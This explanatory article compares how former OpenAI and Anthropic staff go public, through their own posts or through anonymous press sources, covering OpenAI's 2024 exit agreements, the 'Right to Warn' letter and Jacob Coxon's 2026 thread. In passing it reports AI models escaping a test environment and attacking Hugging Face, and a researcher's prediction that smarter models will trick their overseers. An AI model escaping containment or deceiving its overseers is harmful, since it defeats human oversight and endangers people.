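# Former AI lab staff who publish warnings themselves instead of going through reporters

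## Two ways a warning leaves an AI company

Since 2024, several people have left the companies that build the most capable AI systems and then warned the public about what those companies are doing. Most of the well-known cases concern OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Some wrote their own warnings and posted them online under their own names, as Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo did after leaving OpenAI in 2024 and Jacob Coxon did on leaving Anthropic in September 2026. Others talked to journalists who did not name them.

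In one week of November 2026, one warning came out through a reporter and another came directly from a former employee. On November 24, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, for the news site Axios, that many staff no longer believed the two companies could safely release their strongest internal models. She drew on more than two dozen people and named none of them. Two days later, Shaya Zarkesh, who had led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, published *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) under his own name on his website.

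Zarkesh's letter is an example of direct posting, in which someone publishes a warning under their own name and no news organisation decides whether or how it appears. Mills's article relies on anonymous sourcing, in which a reporter knows who the source is but publishes the information without naming them.

Some cases fit neither definition. Zoë Hitzig announced her resignation from OpenAI in a New York Times essay in February 2026. She spoke in her own name, but the paper's editors had to accept the piece first. Others talk to reporters openly, as Joshua Achiam did when the newsletter Platformer reported that OpenAI had dissolved the seven-person mission alignment team he led. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* describes both episodes, which happened the same week that Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, posted his resignation letter on X.

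### What the speaker has signed

Imagine a researcher who tested new models for dangerous behaviour at an AI company. Her managers cut a three-week test to five days so that a product could ship on time. She objected, lost the argument and resigned. She took no documents, but she remembers the meeting and who else was there.

When she joined, she almost certainly signed a confidentiality agreement, a contract that forbids disclosing the company's non-public information, such as the five-day test. It usually still binds her after she leaves. She may also have agreed to a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticising the company, even with public facts or opinions such as "the leadership is reckless".

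She may also worry about her equity. AI companies pay staff partly in shares or similar rights, which vest (become the employee's own) after set periods of work. Someone who leaves early normally loses whatever has not vested. Coxon told Axios, in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that he left before any of his equity vested. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had worked at Anthropic for four months, and that staff there must stay six months before stock vests. If a former employee's equity has vested but the shares do not trade freely, she may depend on the company for a chance to sell them.

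These contracts apply whether the researcher tells a reporter about the five-day test or posts about it herself, because either way she has disclosed it. The routes differ in how easily the company can find out who did it.

### Posting it herself

On the direct route, she writes the warning herself, and nobody edits it unless she asks a friend or a lawyer to. She might include the five-day figure, or she might write only that testing was too short, which lowers her risk under the confidentiality agreement but gives readers less to check. No one will press her to be more specific. An editor would probably have asked Sharma why he was leaving. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) noted that his letter, which ran to two pages with footnotes, did not specify a reason.

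When a former employee publishes a warning herself, she immediately and permanently ties her name and old job to the claim. The company sees the post when everyone else does. If it replies, it does so later and somewhere else, and many people who saw the post will never see the reply.

Former staff who publish their own warnings have little control over the versions reporters then write. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story on Coxon's posts, ran under a headline about what he saw in three years "at the lab", meaning Anthropic. According to Mint, the three years covered his work at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

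### Taking it to a reporter

If she goes through a reporter instead, she first has to choose one and make contact. Before she says anything of substance, they need to agree on terms of attribution, which cover how much the reporter may publish and how the article will describe the source. *Levels of attribution*, a textbook summary from Oxford University Press, lists four levels.

If she speaks on the record, the reporter may quote her by name. On background, the reporter may publish what she says but identifies her only by a description, such as "a former employee who worked on safety testing". The wording of that description is worth negotiating, because if the testing team had six members and one has just resigned, "a former member of the testing team" practically identifies her. On deep background, the reporter may use the information but may not attribute it to anyone. Off the record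 means the reporter may not publish it.

Newsrooms disagree about what else "off the record" rules out. By the traditional definition, which The Washington Post gives in an ethics policy archived in 2020, the reporter may not use the information in further reporting either. Under the Associated Press's staff rules (2006), a reporter can generally take such information to other people and try to get it from them on the record. So our researcher could use the same phrase with two reporters and find that one can't pursue her story while the other starts calling her old colleagues. RTDNA's *Using Confidential Sources*, guidance from an American association of broadcast journalists, tells reporters to agree with the source on what such terms mean before accepting any information. Settling the terms first matters for her too, because the Post does not let sources change the terms for a quotation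 after they have spoken.

Readers don't know who an anonymous source is, but the reporter normally knows exactly, and so does at least one editor. The Post and the Associated Press both require that an editor know. Most of the public believes otherwise, according to News Literacy Matters, a City University of New York site. RTDNA advises reporters to warn a source that they may have to share the source's name inside the newsroom.

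Next the reporter checks the researcher. *Who said that?* (Ashford-Grooms, 2025) reports that editors at the American broadcaster NPR ask whether a source is who she claims to be, whether she was in a position to know, whether the reporter could get the information any other way, and what harm she would face if named. The reporter will also want corroboration from a second person or a document that does not depend on the first source. A colleague who sat in the meeting would count, but one who heard about the shortened test from the researcher would not. The researcher cannot limit these checks to people who agree with her, since the Post does not promise sources that it will refrain from further reporting.

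Then the reporter calls the company. Under what newsrooms call the right of reply, they put an allegation to its target before publication and print the answer. The company might say that another team finished the test later, which the researcher may not know. It might also start guessing who talked. Mills's November article includes replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may hold back even if doing so hurts its own interests.

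Finally, an editor decides whether to run the article, hold it for a second source, or cut it to a paragraph in a longer piece about something else. If it never appears, the researcher has told her secret to several people without warning the public.

| | Direct posting | Anonymous sourcing |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the words | The speaker | The reporter and editors; the source controls at most her own quotations and the terms of attribution |
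| Who checks them | Nobody before publication, unless the speaker asks someone; readers and reporters afterwards | The reporter and at least one editor, before publication |
| Whose name appears | The speaker's | The reporter's; the source appears under an agreed description |
| When the company answers | After publication, if at all | Before publication, with its answer in the article |
| Who can be sued | The speaker, over the post and over any broken contract | The news organisation and the reporter, over the article; the source, over a broken contract, if the company identifies her |

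### Why people choose one or the other

Control of the wording matters most when a warning is hard to summarize. Zarkesh writes that he believes Anthropic's founding premise was sincere and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cares deeply about the world. That sincerity is part of his worry, because people who trust their own company more than its rivals find it easier to justify compromises that keep it ahead. A news story could reduce this to "former employee accuses Anthropic of compromising on safety" and omit the sincerity that makes the argument interesting. On his own site, he had room for the whole argument and could revise the text, which is marked as updated on December 1. A source quoted on the record in the Post can't revise the quotation afterward.

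A person who posts a warning can also publish quickly, because they don't have to wait for a second source. Sharma shared his letter on X on the day he said was his last at Anthropic. Zarkesh took longer, publishing about three months after he quit. He spent much of that time talking with staff at other labs, people in AI safety and journalists who cover the industry, but he still wrote the piece himself.

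His reason has more to do with duty. He argues that few people leave Anthropic, so few have seen it from both inside and outside, and that recent events made him feel "compelled to speak up". Some newsroom rules give people another reason to publish warnings themselves. The Post tells people who want to attack someone personally to do it in their own names. The Associated Press accepts anonymous material only if it is "information and not opinion or speculation", which matters a lot for AI because so many warnings are forecasts. The agency could accept our researcher's anonymous account of the five-day test, but not her belief that the next model will be uncontrollable.

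Gizmodo's *There Was Just an Unusually Unsettling Pentagon-Related Resignation at OpenAI* discusses two disclosures about the company's robotics work that fit this distinction. Unnamed leakers had told Wired that OpenAI was looking for specialists in humanoid robots, a fact that a second person can confirm. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the robotics division, resigned with a public statement that lethal autonomy without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation. That is a judgement, and Gizmodo's writer took it seriously because of the job she had held. Not every outlet draws the line where the Associated Press does. Mills, for example, quotes an unnamed researcher predicting that much smarter models would succeed in tricking the people who oversee them.

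One reason to go through a reporter is protection. Most published explanations of this come from newsrooms, since people who want to stay unnamed seldom publish essays on why. Ashford-Grooms mentions fear of dismissal or jail. An undated Associated Press explainer, *When is it ok to use anonymous sources*, describes whistleblowers who would lose their jobs, or in some countries their freedom or their lives, if anyone traced the information to them. For someone still employed at the company, as some of Mills's sources were, a signed post may well amount to a resignation. Someone who has already left has less to lose, but may still hold equity or need work in a small industry where people know each other. Posting under a made-up name may offer both protection and control, but it gives up most of the audience that the press could bring. The AP explainer bans quoting social media posts when nobody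 knows who is behind them.

A source may also want her account checked. The researcher knows about one shortened test on one team. She can't find out whether the same thing happened on four others, but a reporter who is already talking to people on those teams can. Mills could write that more than two dozen people were involved, which no departing employee could truthfully write alone. An experienced reporter will also have heard corporate denials before and have an editor, and often a lawyer, to review the risky sentences.

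The drawback of anonymity is that nobody can call an unnamed person to speak. After Mills's article came out, the Texas congressman Greg Casar wrote that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Zarkesh could accept such an invitation, but Mills's sources would have to give up the anonymity they had asked for.

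### Reports to a regulator or a board

Our researcher could also skip the public and write to a government agency or the company's board of directors. Unlike a newspaper, an agency with the right legal powers can demand the test records, and a board can overrule the managers or dismiss them. But the agency may take months and publish nothing, and the board may side with the executives she is complaining about.

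The law also treats the channels differently. Whistleblower laws shield people from retaliation for a protected disclosure, which is a report that qualifies because of both its content and its recipient. The same paragraph might therefore be protected in a letter to an agency but not in a post on X or a message to a reporter. A former employee can use more than one channel, but if they post first, the company already knows their name by the time a confidential report arrives.

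## The OpenAI departures of 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on OpenAI's governance team, resigned in April 2024. He explains on his profile at LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI safety write, that he quit "due to losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Gizmodo later quoted the line. OpenAI had also dismissed two other researchers that April, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks.

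In the comments, LessWrong user simeon_c suspected that Kokotajlo had refused to sign an exit agreement and suggested that funders reward him for it. Another user, who was thinking of raising money for him, asked how much he had given up. Kokotajlo answered that he had signed something when he joined, so he was "still not completely free to speak", but that he took on no additional obligations when he left. He thought the equity he gave up was probably about 85% of his family's net worth, and confirmed that this meant he had given up $85 for every $15 the family still had. He wanted to keep his ability to criticise the company, but he wasn't sure yet what he would want to say, and he was "a bit scared of media attention".

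So a public comment thread had revealed, before the press had the story, that leaving OpenAI without signing could cost someone a fortune. This became the central fact of the scandal that followed. Nobody in the thread had produced the contract, and readers could not make much of the claim. One assumed the former employee meant unvested equity, which he would have lost anyway, and corrected the comment later, on learning that OpenAI's terms were "unusually brutal". Another guessed that OpenAI tied vested equity to a signature, but was "really not confident".

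One commenter thought that anyone who had signed such an agreement with a major AI company should probably not lead an AI safety organisation. Another objected that he had signed OpenAI confidentiality agreements at least three times, once just to visit the office and give a talk, and said that non-disparagement agreements were far more troubling. At least one reader responded by listing on his own profile the one agreement he had signed.

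William Saunders was more guarded. In May, posting as William_S, he wrote that he had worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, trying to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and had eventually managed a team of four. He had resigned on February 15. He replied "No comment" when a reader asked him to say more about why he had posted.

Readers concluded that an agreement prevented him from explaining his reasons or mentioning the agreement itself. They may well have been right, but someone who preferred to keep his reasons private could have written the same two words.

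### Jan Leike's thread

The next people to leave were much more senior. In mid-May, just after OpenAI released GPT-4o, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left. Sutskever was a co-founder and the chief scientist, and he and Leike led the superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Leike wrote "I resigned," while Sutskever wrote warmly that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was both safe and beneficial.

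On Friday, May 17, Leike explained his departure in a series of posts on X, which the newsletter writer Zvi reprinted in full in *OpenAI* (2024). Leike had disagreed with the company's leadership about its core priorities for quite some time, until they "reached a breaking point". He thought OpenAI should devote much more of its effort to preparing for the next generations of models, including their security, monitoring and effects on society. His team had sometimes struggled to get compute, the processing power used for AI research. Most headlines used his line that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He ended by telling the staff he was leaving behind that the world was counting on them.

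Leike left out most of what a reporter would have asked him for. He gave no figure for the compute his team had received, did not say who had refused its requests, and named no product that OpenAI had released too early. Zvi noticed that he never mentioned Sam Altman, the chief executive. Leike may have been protecting himself or sparing former colleagues, but the thread gives no way to tell.

At 12:03 p.m. Eastern time, Fortune published *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). Goldman and Kahn relied mostly on the thread and garbled it slightly. Leike had told staff to act with the gravity appropriate to what they were "building", and the article has "doing". Readers could check the article against the thread, which they can't do with a confidential interview. Goldman and Kahn also cited a Bloomberg report, not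 mentioned in the thread, that OpenAI had dissolved the superalignment team and was folding its work into other research.

Other reporters began to fill in the missing detail about compute. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* (2024), a LessWrong post updated as events unfolded, records that someone from the team told TechCrunch that same Friday that OpenAI often denied the team's requests. Within a week, Fortune reported that OpenAI had broken a public promise to give the team compute. A figure came almost two years later, in April 2026, when The New Yorker reported, according to Tech Brew, that the team had received only around 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, against a pledge of 20%.

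In July 2023 OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute the company had secured "to date", for use over the next four years. The team could have received very little in its first year without OpenAI strictly breaking that promise. But OpenAI dissolved the team after about ten months, so it could receive nothing in the remaining three years. The evidence supports Leike's complaint reasonably well, and most of it came from people who talked to reporters.

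OpenAI answered Leike on X too. Altman acknowledged that the company had a lot more to do on safety. On Saturday, May 18, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, followed with a longer post about its general approach to safety. They did not dispute what Leike had written about compute, and they offered no figures of their own. Zvi wrote that the post "seemed to say exactly nothing new", and the LessWrong log's author was just as unimpressed. Both were already critical of OpenAI, but it is hard to find a new commitment in the post.

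### The exit agreement

The American news site Vox was reporting on the departures at the same time. A person with inside knowledge of OpenAI, whom Vox reporter Sigal Samuel did not name, described trust in Altman "collapsing bit by bit, like dominoes falling one by one". Kokotajlo spoke to Vox on the record, despite his nervousness about the media. He said he had joined OpenAI hoping it would behave more responsibly as it got closer to AGI, but had gradually lost trust in its leaders.

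He had also shared details of his exit with another Vox reporter. On May 17, a few hours after Leike's thread, Kelsey Piper published *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024), which offered an explanation for why so few former staff would talk. Piper had seen the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing employees. It forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. If they refused to sign, or signed and then broke it, they could lose all their vested equity. The programmer Simon Willison copied the key passage of the article to his blog.

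For most of them this was a lot of money. Equity at OpenAI meant profit participation units, which give holders a share of the company's profits. Getahun, in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* (2024), cites earlier Business Insider reporting of a $300,000 base salary and a yearly grant of around $500,000 in units. Someone who had stayed a few years could therefore have more equity at stake in the exit papers than they had earned in salary.

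Vox later published several versions of the papers. In one set, which OpenAI (2024) sent to an employee who resigned that year, the cover letter states that anyone with vested units must sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". In exchange for signing, the employee keeps their vested units and receives nothing else.

Under paragraph 14, the employee promises, with no end date, not to make disparaging statements about OpenAI to anyone "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". Under paragraph 10, the employee must keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever", and may discuss them only with a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family. If one of those people talks, the employee is liable. Paragraph 11 entitles OpenAI to take back the equity from anyone who breaks these promises and to recover its legal fees. Disputes go to private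 arbitration, so they might never reach a public courtroom.

Piper wrote that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it. This version is a little narrower, since paragraph 10 covers the "terms and monetary settlement amount", but a former employee with no lawyer and a great deal of money at stake would probably not have tested the difference. Paragraph 5 preserved the employee's right to give information to state and federal agencies, so a person who had signed could still, on paper, report to a regulator what they could not post on X. This does not settle whether the restrictive clauses would survive a legal challenge.

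The confidentiality terms also mattered for what came later. Paragraph 12 of the release defines proprietary information broadly enough to include staffing, practices and even "philosophies". It also confirms that whatever the employee signed on joining remains in force. Kokotajlo refused to sign the release, but his original confidentiality agreement still bound him.

### The signatures

OpenAI began to back down that evening, telling Piper that from then on it would not take equity away from anyone for refusing to sign. When she asked whether this was a change of policy, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

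Altman apologised on Saturday and confirmed that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He wrote that the company had never used it, that he had not known about it but should have, and that a team had already been fixing the paperwork for about a month. He said any former employee who was worried could contact him, which meant that someone who had signed a promise never to criticise OpenAI had to write to its chief executive for permission to do so.

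On May 22, Vox published a second story by Piper, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, some of them awkward for Altman. Former employees had supplied the incorporation papers of the holding company that handled OpenAI's equity, which gave the company several ways to take back vested units or block their sale. Altman had signed the papers on April 10, 2023. Piper wrote that when she found his name three times on the signature page, she messaged her boss on a Sunday night to ask for a call.

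OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governs one of its holding companies, opens with a notice that the company exists to advance the mission of developing safe AGI that benefits all of humanity. A source close to OpenAI complained to the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper that documents meant to put this mission first had instead "set up multiple ways to retaliate" against critics.

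Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a message leaked to Vox that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. But his signature was on a termination letter that plainly stated the 60-day rule. A signature doesn't prove that he read every clause, and Vox claimed only that the documents complicated the apologies. When Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the incorporation papers without Altman's knowledge, Kwon expressed regret for the distress caused but did not directly answer the question.

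The leaked emails are in some ways worse than the contracts. In two cases Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week, a representative answered that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". The company told an employee who wanted two more weeks that not signing "could impact your equity" and that it was "just doing things by the book". Piper checked that last claim with four experts in employment and labour law. One, the California attorney Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

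One former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him new papers with a different threat. He might keep his units, but unless he signed, he would not be "eligible to participate in future tender events". Staff could sell their units only in tender offers, which the company organised occasionally. By shutting him out, OpenAI could have made his equity almost worthless to him while truthfully stating, as Altman did, that it had never clawed anything back.

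### What OpenAI changed

The company gave way in stages over six days.

| Date in 2024 | OpenAI's commitment | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| May 17 | It would no longer cancel the equity of people who refused to sign | Earlier signers still could not criticise the company |
| May 18 | It would fix the exit papers, and worried former staff could contact Altman | Earlier signers still could not criticise the company unless Altman released them |
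| May 22 | It would drop non-disparagement from its standard papers and release former staff from it | Mutual non-disparagement agreements, and the company's control over who could sell |
| May 23 | It wrote to former staff that it had not cancelled vested units and would not do so | Confidentiality agreements, and the company's control over who could sell |

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) documents the last step, OpenAI's message releasing former employees from those clauses, which Bloomberg's reporters saw. According to Bloomberg, the release covered a majority of them, except where the agreement was mutual and the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. On the same day, Quartz reported, OpenAI told CNBC that it had never taken away vested equity, even from people who didn't sign.

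That last claim can be true even though Kokotajlo believed he had given up his equity. The LessWrong log noted the apparent contradiction at the time. The exit letter gave people 60 days to sign, and Kokotajlo left in April, so under its terms his deadline would have fallen at the end of May at the earliest. He had good reason to expect to lose the units, but OpenAI had not yet had occasion to cancel them.

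In its message of May 23, OpenAI promised not to cancel vested units "regardless of whether you executed the agreement". He had not signed, so he would keep his vested equity if OpenAI kept its word. Whether he could sell it depended on future tender offers, and Piper noted that OpenAI had not yet committed to letting its critics take part.

Few people said publicly that the company had released them, and some forum readers doubted that it had released many. Piper replied in a comment that she was quite confident it had, and that most people who got the email had not posted about it.

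Leike's thread drew a concession from Altman and extensive coverage, but no identifiable change in OpenAI's rules. The documents leaked to Vox very probably led OpenAI to release former staff on May 22 and 23. Four days earlier, Altman had offered only to deal with people one at a time. Piper then took the emails and signatures to the company, and Vox received OpenAI's fuller statement the same day the story ran.

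A former employee who had signed could in theory have posted the same papers, but they would have been breaking paragraph 10 under their own name, and the penalty was losing their equity. They would also have had only their own documents. Vox had documents from several people, which made it much harder for OpenAI to dismiss the pressure as a single manager's mistake.

The cause of the smaller retreat on May 17 and 18 is less clear. Leike's thread and Piper's first report came out on the same day, and Vox's sources described an uproar among staff over the report. Altman and Kwon both said the company had begun fixing the exit papers about a month before, which would have been around the time Kokotajlo was leaving. If they were right, his private refusal to sign might have mattered as much as anything he or Vox published. He also used both routes, posting about his equity on a forum and then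 helping a reporter.

### "A Right to Warn"

On June 4 a group of current and former employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, on its own website (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024). They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak obligations to tell governments about them. They said staff are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but broad confidentiality agreements stop them from speaking. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower protections don't help much, because these focus on illegal activity and many of the risks that worry them are not yet regulated.

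Thirteen people signed the letter. Seven gave their names, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, who had declined to comment about a month earlier. The other six signed as "Anonymous", including all four current OpenAI employees who signed and two former ones. The only named signatory still at an AI company was Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

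Six of the letter's signatures were anonymous, which is unusual. The letter's website had no editor to vouch for them, so readers had to trust the seven named signatories that the other six existed and worked where claimed. That trust seems reasonable, since the seven had careers in the field and would have risked a great deal by inventing colleagues.

The signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles. Under the first, a company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or punish critics by "hindering any vested economic benefit". OpenAI had dropped most of its non-disparagement terms twelve days earlier. But "hindering" covers more than cancelling a benefit, so the principle would also stop a company from shutting critics out of tender offers.

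Under the second principle, a company would give staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. The third was a culture of open criticism, in which staff could also speak publicly about risks as long as they protected trade secrets.

Under the fourth and most ambitious principle, companies would promise not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". The signatories accepted that nobody should release such information unnecessarily, and that staff should first try an adequate anonymous process once one existed. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to go public. This principle would have let the researcher with the shortened safety test publish her five-day figure, whereas the first would only have let her call the leadership reckless.

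The group put a press address at the bottom of the letter, and Kokotajlo gave an interview to The New York Times, which published it the same day. He told the paper that he had joined OpenAI in 2022 and had been asked to forecast the technology's progress. He said he had come to expect AGI by 2027 and a high chance that it would catastrophically harm humanity. He had urged Altman to "pivot to safety". When he quit, he wrote to his team that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. On the day the letter came out, he also posted a thread on X repeating why he had resigned and describing his refusal to sign the exit papers.

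VentureBeat reprinted the whole letter, so its readers saw the argument in the signatories' own words. TIME later summarised the demands in a profile of Kokotajlo and noted that confidentiality agreements still bound him. The letter, the interview and the thread all appeared on the same day, so nobody can tell which of them drew the attention.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) criticizes the signatories for calling the company reckless without "offering many details". The criticism is fair, because the letter contains no incident, date or test result from inside any company. The signatories would presumably answer that their contracts prevented them from giving such details, and that this was why they had written the letter. Still, readers had little they could check to judge whether OpenAI was reckless. The Vox documents had been persuasive because they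 were specific. It also helped that they concerned contracts and signatures, which a reporter can verify without understanding how to train a model.

OpenAI told the Times that it was proud of its track record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also cited an anonymous hotline for employees and its Safety and Security Committee, which it had formed the week before, largely from members of its own board. These measures partly meet the second principle, but the signatories had wanted a channel that also reached regulators and an independent organisation. Neither the hotline nor the committee would protect an employee who took confidential information to the public.

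## How far a public post travels

Suppose the researcher with the shortened safety test has 400 followers on X and posts her warning there. At first she reaches only the followers who open the app, perhaps a few dozen people. If one of them has 200,000 followers and reposts her, the warning reaches a much larger group who have never heard of her.

X's software can then spread the post further. The default feed mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts from accounts they don't, and it favours posts the user seems likely to react to. A post that draws many replies and reposts early therefore has a better chance of spreading, and angry replies may help it as much as friendly ones. Finally, reporters may write about the post for people who never use X, though these readers usually see only one or two striking sentences from it.

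X displays a view count on each post. It counts a view when a logged-in user sees the post in the feed, in a search or on the author's profile, even if the user doesn't click on it or follow the author. X also counts repeat views, so someone who sees the post on a phone and later on a laptop adds two. If people saw a post three times each on average, 150 million views would mean 50 million people, and some of them would have scrolled past without reading it.

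News organisations often confuse views with people or accounts. The AP wrote that Jacob Coxon's posts had "reached more than 100 million people overnight". In the Fortune article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported the same views as "over 100 million accounts on X". Nobody outside X knows how many people or accounts saw the posts.

### Jacob Coxon's thread

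Coxon was 27 and almost unknown when he posted seven short messages on X on the evening of Tuesday, September 8, 2026. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, says the first was Coxon's first post on X, so he had hardly any followers.

In the first message, Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic that day after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He was referring to AI systems that far exceed human abilities. In the second message, he predicted that such systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power and resources.

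The line that most people remember is in the third message, where Coxon wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is over. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but he hears them express fear in private.

He then tried to explain why they keep building it. He thought many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, but they believed that no one else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to build it first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch from "a private company's Slack", meaning its internal chat.

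The sixth message was more hopeful. In July, OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI research. Coxon thought the incident had made it easier for American companies to agree to slow down together, though preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models. He ended by asking researchers at the labs whether they wanted to stay quiet or call for different conditions.

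Nearly all of this is either a forecast or a report of what other people believe. Coxon named no colleague and described no incident he had witnessed inside either company. The next day he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what the pressure to race would do later. Axios's *Scoop* (2026) also covered the equity he gave up. According to the Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he rejects the label "whistleblower" because he was only saying in public what researchers say in private.

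Forlini (2026), a reporter at Fortune, complained that the former employee did not tell people what to do about his warning. Ordinary readers could reasonably make the same complaint, since his suggestions were for AI companies, their staff and governments.

### The view count

The thread had nearly 76 million views by the following morning, according to ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, an article for marketers that credits Deadline and Axios for its numbers. Axios reported over 115 million on September 9. Alberto saw 140 million about a day after the thread took off, and Forlini reported over 150 million on the afternoon of September 10.

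The post had 169 million views, 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts on the morning of September 13, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the pseudonymous technology blogger paddo (2026). About two thirds of those views had come within roughly a day of posting. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*, which probably dates from the second half of September, puts the views at more than 170 million, so the count had almost stopped growing after a week or two.

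The 169 million views that paddo cites are for the first message in the thread, which does not mention anyone dying. X counts views of each message separately, so this is not the number of times people saw the "kill us all" line on Coxon's account. Some readers would have opened the whole thread, and others saw the line in a screenshot or a news report.

### The Wall Street Journal exclusive

Coxon appears to have arranged a newspaper story before he posted anything, as several accounts of the episode claim. Amrith Ramkumar wrote the story for The Wall Street Journal, and the Greek outlet To Vima republished it. In an interview quoted in the story, Coxon says that things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027. He also says it is "kind of insane" that this work happens on the laptops of engineers in San Francisco rather than in a desert bunker like the Manhattan Project. Neither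 remark is in the thread, and the article doesn't mention the thread.

Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reports that Coxon gave the Journal an exclusive before posting. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, also says he coordinated the story in advance. Paddo repeats a less certain claim, attributed only to unnamed sceptics, that the article appeared 18 minutes before the thread.

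The best-known direct post by a former AI employee was also launched through the press. Coxon chose his own words on X and needed no editor's approval, but a reporter also interviewed him, asked Anthropic for comment and brought the story to readers who trust a national newspaper more than a stranger's first post. On September 9, PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) covered the warning by interviewing Ramkumar.

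People who work on AI policy also helped spread the thread. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo and two policy advocates reposted it within 15 minutes. The conservative site presents this as a reason for suspicion, but concedes that none of it necessarily disproves what Coxon wrote. Lambert has no proof but suspects that Coxon told advocacy groups about his plan and asked them to spread the word. He considers this normal practice.

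Coxon's accounts of whether he had help are a little hard to reconcile. When the Fox News host Bret Baier asked him whether he had worked with any third parties on coming forward, Coxon answered, "Not at all." He later said in an interview that he had decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety, who quickly amplified him. He may have taken "third parties" to mean organisations. But according to Asianet Newsable, Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, had been helping to arrange his interviews. Pirate Wires cited two unnamed people and an email in which the firm tried to book him for September 9. Neither Coxon nor the firm immediately responded to Pirate Wires' questions.

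A firm may book interviews for someone after a post makes him famous without having planned the post. Still, the thread is probably a poor example of what one person can do alone with an X account.

### Interviews and politicians

Over the following days, Coxon spoke to Fox News, Axios, Wired, Time and CBS News. NPR discussed the thread on September 9 in a segment carried by the Oregon station KLCC (2026), and the presenter called the prediction about the end of the decade "really jaw-dropping". In Turkey, Cumhuriyet's *Anthropic çalışanı Coxon'un istifası, geniş yankı uyandırdı* reported that the American billionaire Bill Ackman had quoted the post and called it worrying. Alberto heard about the post from relatives and friends who don't work in technology.

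Within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". A former British Treasury minister wanted an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Lichtenberg writes that no earlier warning from the industry had produced such an immediate response from both American parties. ContentGrip reports that the Republican congresswoman Anna Paulina Luna called for a special session of Congress on AI.

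Some of what followed was already under way. The AP reported that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon on Wednesday and said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development. But the Journal reported on the day of the thread that he and Representative Greg Casar had introduced such a bill the week before. Although the accounts differ on whether the bill had been introduced, Sanders clearly didn't get the idea from Coxon.

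The companies' leaders soon had to respond too. On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to pace its progress, and the next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Paddo points out that they agreed mainly about the danger. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models, but Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

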